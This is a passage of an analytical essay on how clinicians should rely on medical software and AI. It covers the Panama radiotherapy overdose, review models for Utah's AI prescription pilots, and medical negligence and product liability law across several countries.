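In the model, a sign appears immediately, but many injuries take time to develop. Suppose half of faulty uses lead to an obvious injury, but the hospital treats another 30 patients before the injury shows. An unchecked fault then affects about 32 patients instead of two. So limited trust can be a poor way to handle a fault even when the fault is certain to be discovered.

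It also assumes that a check that misses a fault today has a fresh chance of finding it tomorrow. Often the check tests the wrong thing and will miss the fault every time, as with the start-up light in Białystok. If a check always finds four in five faults but can never find the rest, then with *s* = 0.02 an average of 10 patients are affected, not 0.25.

The model assumes that everyone stops as soon as one person notices a warning sign. If 50 doctors each stopped only after seeing a sign in one of their own patients, a fault with *s* = 0.5 would affect 100 patients instead of two. The case for relying on warning signs instead of routine checks therefore depends on clinicians reporting the signs they see as well as stopping.

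Finally, the model counts only lasting faults. It leaves out both the ordinary errors that reviewers catch and the correct recommendations that they override.

### The Panama accident

In 2000 and 2001, a cancer hospital in Panama City gave 28 patients far too much radiation because its staff trusted a computer's figures. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) reports that the treatment machine was working properly and that the error arose in the planning system, a program that calculates how long to give radiation to deliver the prescribed dose.

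The hospital, the Instituto Oncológico Nacional, used metal blocks to shield healthy tissue from the beam. Staff traced the outline of each block on a digitising tablet so that the program could allow for it. The program accepted at most four blocks for each beam direction, but one oncologist wanted to use five. At first the physicists left out the smallest block. They knew this made the dose a few per cent too low and accepted it as a temporary solution.

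In August 2000 they found a way around the limit by entering several blocks as one. They traced the inner edges of all the blocks in one loop and then the outer edges in a second. Nobody wrote the method down or tested it, but because it was also quicker, they used it even for patients with only four blocks.

If both loops ran in the same direction, the program calculated only about half the radiation that actually reached a point ten centimetres deep, so it doubled the treatment time to compensate. If the loops ran in opposite directions, the time was essentially correct. The program gave no warning, and its diagram showed the blocks in the right places either way.

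Strictly speaking, the program may not have malfunctioned, since it had probably contained this flaw from the beginning. The flaw was harmless until a change in how people used the program turned it into a lasting fault. This distinction makes no difference for the patients or for the model.

The manual called the program a "decision support system" and told users to verify its results independently. At the hospital, a second physicist checked that staff had correctly copied the prescription and the computer's figures into the patient's chart. But nobody recalculated the treatment time by hand because, according to the IAEA, the staff implicitly assumed that the computer's output was correct. The check therefore did not detect that the computer's figure was wrong.

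A conventional functional check would have missed the fault too. In February 2001, while the hospital was still using the new method, outside auditors tested the program with no blocks, with a wedge-shaped filter and with a single block. They measured doses within 2.1 per cent of those prescribed. The auditors did not test several blocks entered together, because nobody had told them about the new method. For this fault, *d* was close to zero for the audit and close to one for a hand calculation, because a doubled treatment time would have been hard to miss.

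The staff also had little chance of noticing the fault during treatment. The hospital treated 70 to 80 people a day, and in the evening often only a technologist was present. Patients had their follow-up at another site, usually with an oncologist who had not prescribed their treatment. Radiation to the pelvis often causes bowel trouble even at the right dose, so early symptoms could look like ordinary side effects.

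In November 2000 the oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review those patients' treatment plans. The physicists checked the charts and found nothing wrong. More patients developed similar symptoms in December, but the physicists did not find the error until March 2001. By the time the IAEA's experts had examined the cases, eight of the 28 patients had died, at least five of them probably from the radiation. The experts expected about three quarters of the survivors to develop serious complications.

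The November review is the most troubling part for the principle of limited trust because the oncologists recognised the warning sign and acted on it, but the physicists repeated the kind of check that had already failed, and treatment continued. According to the IAEA's dose tables, at least six of the patients were treated in December or later. Reacting to a warning sign protects patients only if the investigation can find the fault, and the IAEA recommends that it include manual recalculation and dose measurements.

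By a rough calculation, routine checking would probably have been worth the effort. About 1,100 patients a year received radiotherapy at the hospital. If recalculating each plan had taken 15 minutes, checking them all would have taken 275 hours a year. Even if a fault like this occurred only once in ten years, that would have been about 100 hours of checking for each of the 28 patients spared. That is a lot of work, but without it many of these patients were likely to be severely injured or die.

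A single test in August 2000 would have been much more worthwhile, because faults are far more likely just after a change than on an ordinary day. Even if the physicists had estimated only a one-in-20 chance that their new method would go wrong, a test would have spared 1.4 patients on average for perhaps an afternoon's work. Limited trust does not justify skipping such a test, because the makers had never offered any assurance about the new method.

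### The cost of stopping

Stopping at a warning sign also has drawbacks, because the hospital loses the program's benefits and patients may have to wait or rely on a worse fallback. If the program turns out to be sound, this disruption was unnecessary.

The decision depends on the probability *p* that the program is faulty. Suppose that, per 1,000 patients, a sound program prevents *b* more serious injuries than the fallback would, while a faulty one causes *h* more. Stopping during the investigation is then better on average if

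*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*, or equivalently *p* > *b* / (*b* + *h*)

If *b* is 5 and *h* is 20, the hospital should stop using the program once the probability of a fault exceeds 20 per cent. In the earlier wrist-fracture example, three misses in ten raised this probability to about 11 per cent, and four raised it to about a third. The hospital would therefore keep using the program after three misses, with closer checks, and stop after four. If the fallback were so poor that *b* was 30, the threshold would be 60 per cent. If the fallback were just as good as the program, the hospital should stop on any real suspicion of a fault.

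The physicists in Panama had an almost equally good fallback. They could have gone back to entering four blocks separately, with an error of a few per cent. They therefore needed very little evidence to justify giving up the new method, and one group of patients with strange symptoms was probably enough. The hospital could have gone on treating everyone in the meantime.

A hospital can usually postpone a routine scan for a day while somebody tests the program, but a patient with suspected sepsis can't wait. A quick test makes it easier to stop using the program, because patients go without it for an hour instead of a week.

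False alarms are likely to outnumber real faults. Suppose a fault begins once in 10,000 uses, while a harmless coincidence triggers a stop once in 1,000. The hospital will stop using the software for about ten false alarms for each real fault. If each stop puts 50 patients on the fallback, and the fallback leads to five more serious injuries per 1,000 patients, the ten false alarms cause 2.5 additional serious injuries.

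The sensitive trigger may still be worth using. If it doubles *s* from 0.02 to 0.04, a fault affects 25 patients instead of 50. The trigger then does more good than harm if more than one in ten affected patients would have suffered a serious injury. If the program's mistakes are mostly trivial, the hospital would do better to wait for stronger evidence. Staff may also start to ignore frequent alarms, as they did in Indiana, and that harm is harder to quantify.

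In April 2026, Utah had to decide whether to stop a pilot program it had approved, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians review the program's decisions in the first stage. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The state declined, pointing to the physicians' review of every refill.

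Doctronic had already argued that doing without its service was risky too. The company, quoted in Medical Economics (2026), described someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, cannot get an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke. Doctronic has an obvious interest in this argument, which applies only to patients who could not get a refill another way. For those patients, though, the alternative to the service may be no treatment. The state's decision seems defensible while a physician reviews each refill before it reaches the pharmacy, but it would need a better reason once that review ended.

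### Samples and second readers

A hospital can have someone review a random sample of cases instead of checking all or none of them. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians in Doctronic's pilot review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and then a random sample of about 10 per cent. In the model, reviewing a sample soon after use increases the chance that each affected case reveals the fault. The table assumes that reviewers recognise the fault in 80 per cent of the affected cases they look at.

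| Arrangement (illustrative) | Reviews per 1,000 patients | Average affected if *s* = 0.5 | Average affected if *s* = 0.02 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No routine review | 0 | 2.0 | 50 |
| Random 10 per cent, straight after use | 100 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Every case, straight after use | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Every case, before use | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Reviewing a sample of cases prevents four fifths of the affected cases when a fault is hard to notice, with a tenth of the work of reviewing every case, but it hardly helps when the fault is obvious. Reviewing every case afterwards takes as much time as reviewing it beforehand and lets roughly one more patient receive a faulty recommendation. Later review is acceptable for a cream that the patient can stop using the next day, but not for a single large dose of radiation.

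A random sample is a poor way to find faults that affect only a few patients. If a program fails only for people with one kidney, and one patient in 500 has one kidney, a 10 per cent sample will include about one such person for every 5,000 patients. The hospital should therefore add to the sample some cases from groups in which mistakes are especially likely or dangerous.

In double reading, two people assess the same case. If one reviewer finds a fault 80 per cent of the time and a second does so independently, together they find it 96 per cent of the time. With *s* = 0.02, this lowers the average number of affected patients per fault from about 0.25 to 0.04. The second reader takes as much time as the first but spares only one more patient for every five faults. If the faults are rare, that is usually not worth the extra time, although the ordinary errors a second reader catches may justify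 having one.

The benefit shrinks further if the two readers aren't independent. Two doctors who have both seen the program's answer may make the same mistake, and the two physicists in Panama would have missed the error however often they compared the chart with the printout. After the accident, American consultants recalculated two of the cases with a different planning system and confirmed the error. A hospital could run this kind of recalculation automatically and have a person look only at the disagreements. This would take little staff time, but it would work only if the two programs didn't share the same faulty data or rule.

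### Utah's staged release for acne prescriptions

Staged release starts with full review and relaxes it as evidence accumulates. A one-year pilot in Utah, which began on 5 October 2026, lets Nolla Health's AI system issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. From the second stage on, the system is no longer decision support in the strict sense, because the patient receives the prescription before a clinician makes any decision.

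The program's limited task makes this less alarming. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the program treats only adults, offers only creams and other topical treatments, and doesn't cover severe acne. It uses facial photographs and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved pathways. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in real cases.

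Checking the first 100 patients is enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the program makes a serious mistake for one patient in 100, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 100 will be affected. Over 500 patients, that chance falls below 1 per cent. But if the mistake affects one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61 per cent chance that it will not occur among the first 500.

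At each later stage, a fault can also affect more patients before a physician sees it. Suppose the program treats 100 patients a week and an update stops it from asking about pregnancy. Doctors generally advise against certain acne creams during pregnancy, but a patient who was never asked might not notice anything wrong. With the second stage's daily reviews, the program would treat about seven patients on average before the next review. With weekly reviews, it would treat about 50, and the sample might not include anyone for whom the missing question mattered.

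Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review under staged designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous". As a general objection this goes too far, since a physician who must approve every acne cream indefinitely has less time for patients who need a physician. But it identifies a real weakness. Good results from the first 500 patients are evidence about the program those patients used, and a later update or a change in the patients can make them irrelevant. A good design would therefore return to full review after every major change and relax it again only when the new results justified that.

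Staged release also works better with a pass mark. Without one, the next stage may begin simply because the program has handled enough patients. The Utah Department of Commerce set such marks for Legion, another company that uses AI to renew prescriptions. Physicians must agree with more than 98 per cent of the first 250 decisions, which they review before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and with more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The first mark allows at most four disagreements, so a program with a true disagreement rate of 1 per cent would pass it about nine times in ten, and one with a rate of 5 per cent less than once in 100.

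Doctronic's early results show why the first stage matters. When its pilot began, the state told Axios that, according to company data, the AI matched doctors in more than 99 per cent of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). During the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of its recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, and a disagreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. But if the pilot had started with the 10 per cent sample, physicians would have seen only about a tenth of these disagreements, after the prescriptions had gone out.

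Passing through the stages doesn't give a program the status of an approved device. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla says that the state is not endorsing the technology, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring, and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Utah can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

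## How courts judge clinicians who relied on software

A doctor who neglects a duty is liable only for harm that the neglect caused. In the 1960s English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, a casualty doctor sent home a vomiting night watchman without examining him, and the man died of arsenic poisoning. The doctor had been negligent, but the widow lost her claim because her husband would have died even with proper treatment.

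A patient who blames a doctor's use of software must prove that the doctor breached the standard of care and that the breach caused an injury. *The Consequences of the AI Act and Proposed AI Liability Directive* (2024) explains that English courts sometimes relax the second requirement and accept proof that the breach materially contributed to the injury.

### Four versions of the standard

In Poland, where limited trust belongs to criminal law, the court acquits the doctor if there is reasonable doubt about the breach, its link to the injury or the doctor's personal fault. In Germany, England and the United States, the usual case is a claim for damages, which is easier to prove.

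German courts compare the treatment with what a competent specialist in the field would have done (the *Facharztstandard*). Eichelberger notes that the doctor owes what is possible and reasonable in the situation, which may be less than the best care available anywhere. But the doctor may have to tell the patient that better treatment exists elsewhere.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies two tests from English law to software. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. The patient in *Bolam* was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint, and lost because doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use them. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can reject an indefensible practice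 even if many doctors follow it.

American courts ask what a competent physician would have done in similar circumstances. Some states look mainly to customary practice and others to what is reasonable. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) stresses that American jurors choose between experts hired by the two sides, while German judges usually appoint an independent expert whose opinion often decides the case.

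### Following, rejecting, skipping and continuing

Suppose the woman with the blood clot had suffered a serious bleed after her doctor approved the standard dose on Wednesday without opening her new kidney result. The rule that doctors check kidney function before giving this drug exists to prevent such bleeding. A German expert would say that a competent specialist looks at the latest result, and the patient's expert would probably tell an American jury the same. An English doctor would struggle to find responsible colleagues who don't look at it. The program's recommendation would be a poor defence in all four countries. But if the laboratory had mistakenly reported a normal result and the woman had seemed well, the doctor could have followed the same wrong advice without any breach.

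Causation is harder, because the drug sometimes causes bleeding even at the right dose. Suppose 5 in 100 such patients bleed on the full dose and 2 in 100 on the reduced one. The probability that the overdose caused this patient's bleed is then roughly

(5 − 2) ÷ 5 = 60 per cent

That is more than half, so it could satisfy a civil court in England, where the patient must prove the claim on the balance of probabilities. It is far too low for a criminal conviction in Poland. If 3 in 100 patients bled on the reduced dose, the probability would fall to 40 per cent, and the English claim might fail too. Berz notes that English judges are in any case reluctant to accept statistics about a population as proof about one person.

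A doctor may also reject correct advice, and a court would then examine the reason. Suppose the program had used Wednesday's result and recommended the reduced dose, but the doctor gave the full dose because the program "always exaggerates". The breach is the same as before, since the doctor ignored the patient's kidney function, but it is easier to prove because the program had displayed the correct dose. If the doctor had instead suspected a mixed-up blood sample and ordered a new test, an expert might well defend the decision to wait.

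Skipping a functional check leads to liability less often. A doctor who missed the small grey date showing that a drug database was outdated would have a better defence in Poland than in Germany. In England and the United States, the outcome would depend largely on whether other competent doctors check the date. Even if they do, the claim fails when the old database gave the same dose as the new one.

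Continuing to rely on software after a warning sign is the hardest conduct to defend. *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* (Rowland, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2022) suggests that clinicians who act on wrong data from a health app are more likely to be liable if they had reason to suspect the data, for instance because a value was far outside the usual range or the app was known to collect data badly. A paediatrician who had seen a program return the same list for three different children would likewise have reason to suspect it when treating a fourth. In Germany, a court might call relying on it again a gross error. If the error was of a kind that could cause the injury, the court would then presume under section 630h(5) of the Civil Code that it did, and the paediatrician would have to prove otherwise.

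### Why ordinary care was the safest choice

In 2019 the American legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen considered what would happen when AI recommended something other than standard care. In their example, an AI system recommends a dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. There are eight possible combinations, because the recommendation may be standard or nonstandard, it may be right or wrong, and the physician may accept or reject it.

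The analysis predicted liability in only two scenarios. In both, the physician harms the patient by giving a nonstandard dose, either by rejecting the system's correct advice to give the standard dose or by following its incorrect advice to give a nonstandard one. A physician who always gave the standard dose would avoid liability, even after rejecting advice that would have saved the patient. The law therefore encouraged physicians to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

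If physicians give standard care to avoid liability, patients could lose much of the software's benefit. Suppose a program recommends a nonstandard dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A physician who gives all 100 the standard dose avoids liability but gives 80 of them the worse treatment. If the physician follows the program instead, those 80 do better, but the other 20 may have grounds to sue.

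The prediction depended on what counted as standard care in 2019. Once guidelines recommend a program and most specialists follow it, its advice can become the standard for that task. Berz reports that the English health service already uses AI to help read prostate scans and stroke images. *Bolitho* also lets English courts criticise doctors who ignore useful technology, and they have criticised doctors who illogically failed to refer a patient for an available test. But American courts have traditionally protected physicians who follow a respectable minority practice, even an old-fashioned one. A physician who gives established care against a program's advice is therefore still fairly safe under legal doctrine, though perhaps less so before a jury.

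### Better software and the duty to follow it

Berz argues that a doctor is not negligent merely for declining to defer to software that outperforms the average physician. The software may not outperform that particular doctor, and its advantage may not extend to the patient being treated. Doctors also usually can't judge whether the patients in the training data resemble their own. Always following the more accurate system could improve average results while harming patients whom the data represent poorly, such as those with rare diseases.

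Berz would recognise a duty to use a program under three conditions. A regulator must have approved it, and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the English health service, must have endorsed it. Its makers must also have disclosed its scope, the origin of its data and its limits before doctors start using it. A doctor who then did not use the program would have to explain why. Sufficient reasons would include that the program was unavailable, that the patient had refused or that the case lay outside its design, but not that the doctor was uneasy about computers.

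Berz adds that a doctor has a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the program made it. Even then, the doctor may depart from it for a good reason. Following an endorsed program is also normally reasonable, unless the program has never been validated for patients like the one being treated or its output conflicts with other findings. When a patient's life is at risk and the program gives no discernible reason for its recommendation, the doctor may have to confirm the result by conventional means.

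Requiring endorsement is sensible, because a specialist body can examine evidence that no ward doctor has time to read. The case for requiring an explanation is less convincing, because explanations can create trust without improving judgment, as the citations in the CORA study seem to have done. A doctor who knows that a program has done well on thousands of similar patients has a good reason to take its advice seriously, even without an explanation.

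Courts accept drug trials and guidelines as evidence of good practice, even though these also rest on averages and can't show what is true of an individual doctor. The doubt about whether software outperforms a particular doctor also weakens as the gap between software and doctors grows. When a system outperforms generalists by as much as MAI-DxO did on very hard cases, few of them can plausibly claim to be as good as the system. They still would not have to accept every diagnosis, but it would be hard for them to justify dismissing one without further tests.

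Berz's article covers software that analyses medical data and expressly excludes generative AI. Its scheme therefore does not apply to a doctor who ignores a chatbot's suggestion, although the suggestion might point to a symptom that no competent doctor would overlook.

### Who has to prove what

Patients normally have to prove the breach, but they rarely know what happened inside the hospital. The German presumption of error for fully controllable risks, in section 630h(1) of the Civil Code, makes sense for an infusion pump. A properly maintained and correctly set pump should not deliver ten times the dose. If it does, somebody has probably made a mistake, and the hospital has the maintenance records.

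The same inference doesn't work for a program that recognises skin cancer. Such a program misses some melanomas even when the hospital has installed, updated and monitored it perfectly, so a miss is weak evidence that anyone was careless. This is another reason to doubt, as Eichelberger does, that the presumption suits systems that learn.

German patients have another advantage if the records are incomplete. Under section 630h(3), if an essential medical step should be in the record but isn't, the court presumes that the doctor did not take it. A doctor who checked the woman's kidneys but didn't record it could struggle to prove the check.

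English courts reach a similar result less formally. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, and the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had caused the gap in the evidence. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the court drew no such inference from a missing call log, since nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz concludes that a hospital could suffer the same disadvantage as the employer in *Keefe* if it had a duty to keep a program's outputs, or a record of how the doctor had weighed them, and failed to do so.

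English patients can sometimes also argue that the court should infer negligence from the accident itself, as when a surgeon leaves a swab inside someone. Berz doubts that this argument will work for algorithms, because even validated systems produce false positives and false negatives. Prosecutors have none of these aids and must prove the doctor's fault from the evidence.

### What mock jurors think

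Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested the 2019 predictions on American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They recruited about 2,000 people in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each participant read one version of the ovarian cancer case, in which an AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 milligrams, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

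Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts. Higher ratings in the table mean that participants found the decision more reasonable.

| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
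| Accepted advice to give the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice, gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice, gave the nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Price, Gerke and Cohen's analysis implied that the physician in the second row would be liable and the one in the third row would not. Jurors in 2020 thought the second-row physician's decision was slightly more reasonable, but in the later samples the difference was not statistically significant. Jurors therefore seem to give a physician about as much credit for following the AI as for following standard practice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI.

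The penalty for going against both the AI's advice and standard practice was much smaller in the replication. The gap between the first and last rows was 1.9 points in 2020 and 0.7 among American adults in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues say the German physicians gave weight to both standard care and the AI, but only accepting or rejecting the AI's advice had a statistically significant effect. These physicians may simply have favoured colleagues who followed the AI.

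The experiment left out most of a trial, including expert testimony and jury deliberation. A real jury would hear an oncologist explain what the nonstandard dose, which was five times the standard one, does to a patient. Tobia and colleagues point out that most malpractice claims settle before a jury decides them, although lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI. That share was half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it and the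 radiologist had disagreed.

Telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong helped the radiologists. Only a third of these participants sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume that AI is always right.

Evidence of a program's error rate also corrects for a bias in which cases reach court. Suppose a program flags 100 scans for bleeding, and 90 of the flags are false alarms. A radiologist dismisses all 90 false alarms and, by mistake, two correct flags. Only the two injured patients have a reason to sue, so a jury would hear that the radiologist ignored a correct warning but not that the radiologist spared 90 other patients unnecessary treatment.

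When a radiologist consults the AI also affects how people judge a missed diagnosis. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports an experiment with 282 participants, published in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the hypothetical case, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Nearly 75 per cent of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

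Both radiologists reached the same wrong conclusion, so participants were rewarding the second radiologist's procedure. That is defensible, since negligence depends on the care someone took. But the result also gives hospitals a legal reason to pay for second readings whether or not they catch more bleeds. Bettelheim (2026) reported in November, in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, that research had again found that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

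### Claims that have reached the courts

Real verdicts would be better evidence than experiments, but there are few of them. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were still too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Patients may still have been injured. Rowland and colleagues cite a 2019 review of telehealth companies that sell directly to patients, which found no malpractice claim that a court had heard, probably because nearly all such claims settle.

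Claims about older technology give some idea of whom patients blame. In an analysis reported by Rowland and colleagues, only two of 123 American malpractice claims involving robotic surgery between 2000 and 2017 cited a device failure. Claims related to electronic records at one insurer rose from seven in 2010 to 22 a year in 2017 and 2018. Some arose from copied or incorrect entries and others from faults in the systems, including alarms that did not work.

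In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). No clinician is a defendant. Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care and so delayed treatment for a blood clot in his lungs. Even a judgment in his favour would do little to establish how carefully a doctor must check a program's advice, because Winters used the chatbot as a patient.

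### Whether clinicians take the blame for software

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may absorb liability for software as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. The clinician cannot fully understand the software's recommendation, but guidance in England requires a professional to make the final decision, so the professional is the obvious person to sue. They compare this with the position of drivers of partly automated cars. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before the first impact, which left the driver no time to react.

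Lawton and colleagues also give practical reasons for suing the clinician. To win against a software company, a patient in England must identify a defect in a complicated product and prove it with expensive expert evidence. A negligence claim against the doctor requires less evidence, and the hospital, which is liable for its employees' negligence, can pay.

The first reply to the argument is that the hospital is liable, so an employed doctor seldom pays the damages. But the claim still depends on a finding that the doctor was at fault, and that finding can harm the doctor's career and cause great distress. The reply fails in criminal cases, because a convicted doctor must serve the sentence personally.

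Negligence law does not hold doctors responsible for faults they could not reasonably have noticed, so the paediatrician whose reminder to test for lead disappeared without warning has a good defence in all four countries. If courts apply the tests properly, doctors answer only for their own failures, and the principle of limited trust makes this explicit.

That defence is weaker when the hospital has made careful work impossible. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that buys a fast, accurate program, reduces its physicians to checking the output, and gives them more patients because checking takes less time. The physicians soon approve everything. Each of them formally supervised the system, so a court may blame the physician for a mistake caused largely by the clinic's schedule.

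In such a case, the patient can sue the hospital directly for a badly organised system or poor training. A doctor who has to pay can also seek a contribution from the software company, but Lawton and colleagues warn that the company's contract may exclude this. They mention a proposal for clinicians and developers to share the risk through insurance. They also prefer programs that predict the results of each treatment instead of recommending one, because clinicians would then make decisions they understand.

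*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association called in November for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The association wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations, and it wants hospitals and others who require the use of a product to be responsible for its harmful errors.

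It is reasonable to hold hospitals responsible for tools they impose, since a doctor who cannot refuse a program has little control over the risk. But the protection for physicians needs careful drafting. If "used as intended" covered a doctor who entered the data correctly and then approved the dose without reading it, doctors would lose a good reason to check the patient's kidney function.

### Claims against the manufacturer

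The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier to sue the software's maker. It expressly covers software and AI systems, whereas lawyers disputed whether software without hardware was a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. Member states must write the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

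Under the directive, a patient must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise later from updates they control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety.

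The rules on evidence matter most for opaque software. If a patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. If proof is still excessively difficult because the case is complex, the patient may only have to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to rebut that presumption.

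Suppose an update to a dosing program disables its rule for patients with failing kidneys, and a woman in Kraków bleeds after receiving the full dose. Under the new rules, she could sue the manufacturer without proving who wrote the faulty code or why. Even if her doctor should have caught the error, the manufacturer would owe her the same amount. But the manufacturer could seek a contribution from the hospital under national law, and a prosecutor could still charge the doctor.

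Liability for ordinary errors is harder to establish. If a skin app is as accurate as its maker states, a patient whose melanoma it missed may be unable to show that the app is defective. *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (Duffourc and Gerke, 2024) identifies such a gap in American and European law for injuries caused by an opaque system that worked as designed and whose maker followed the safety rules. If the doctor also took reasonable care, the patient may have nobody to claim against.

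The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so it may cover hospitals that write their own programs. The directive does not directly benefit English patients. Lawton and colleagues explain that the British law of 1987 still follows the old European model and appears not to cover software supplied without hardware, so the doctor and the hospital remain easier to sue.
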